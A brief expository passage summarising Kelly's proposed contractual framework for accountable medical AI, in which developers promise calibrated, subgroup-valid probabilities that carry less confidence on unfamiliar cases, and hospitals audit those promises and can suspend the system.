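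A doctor can't judge from one patient whether "70%" is accurate, however it is worded. Kelly, in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, assigns that job to the health system. Developers would make three promises: that stated probabilities match outcomes, that this holds for each group of patients the system is meant for, and that the system reports less confidence when a case differs from those it was trained on. The hospital would check these promises against its own records and could suspend the system if the calibration error rose significantly above its level at launch. Kelly's "contract" doesn't define legal liability, and many of the measures have no accepted threshold, but it would give doctors and patients a basis for deciding whether to believe the stated probability.
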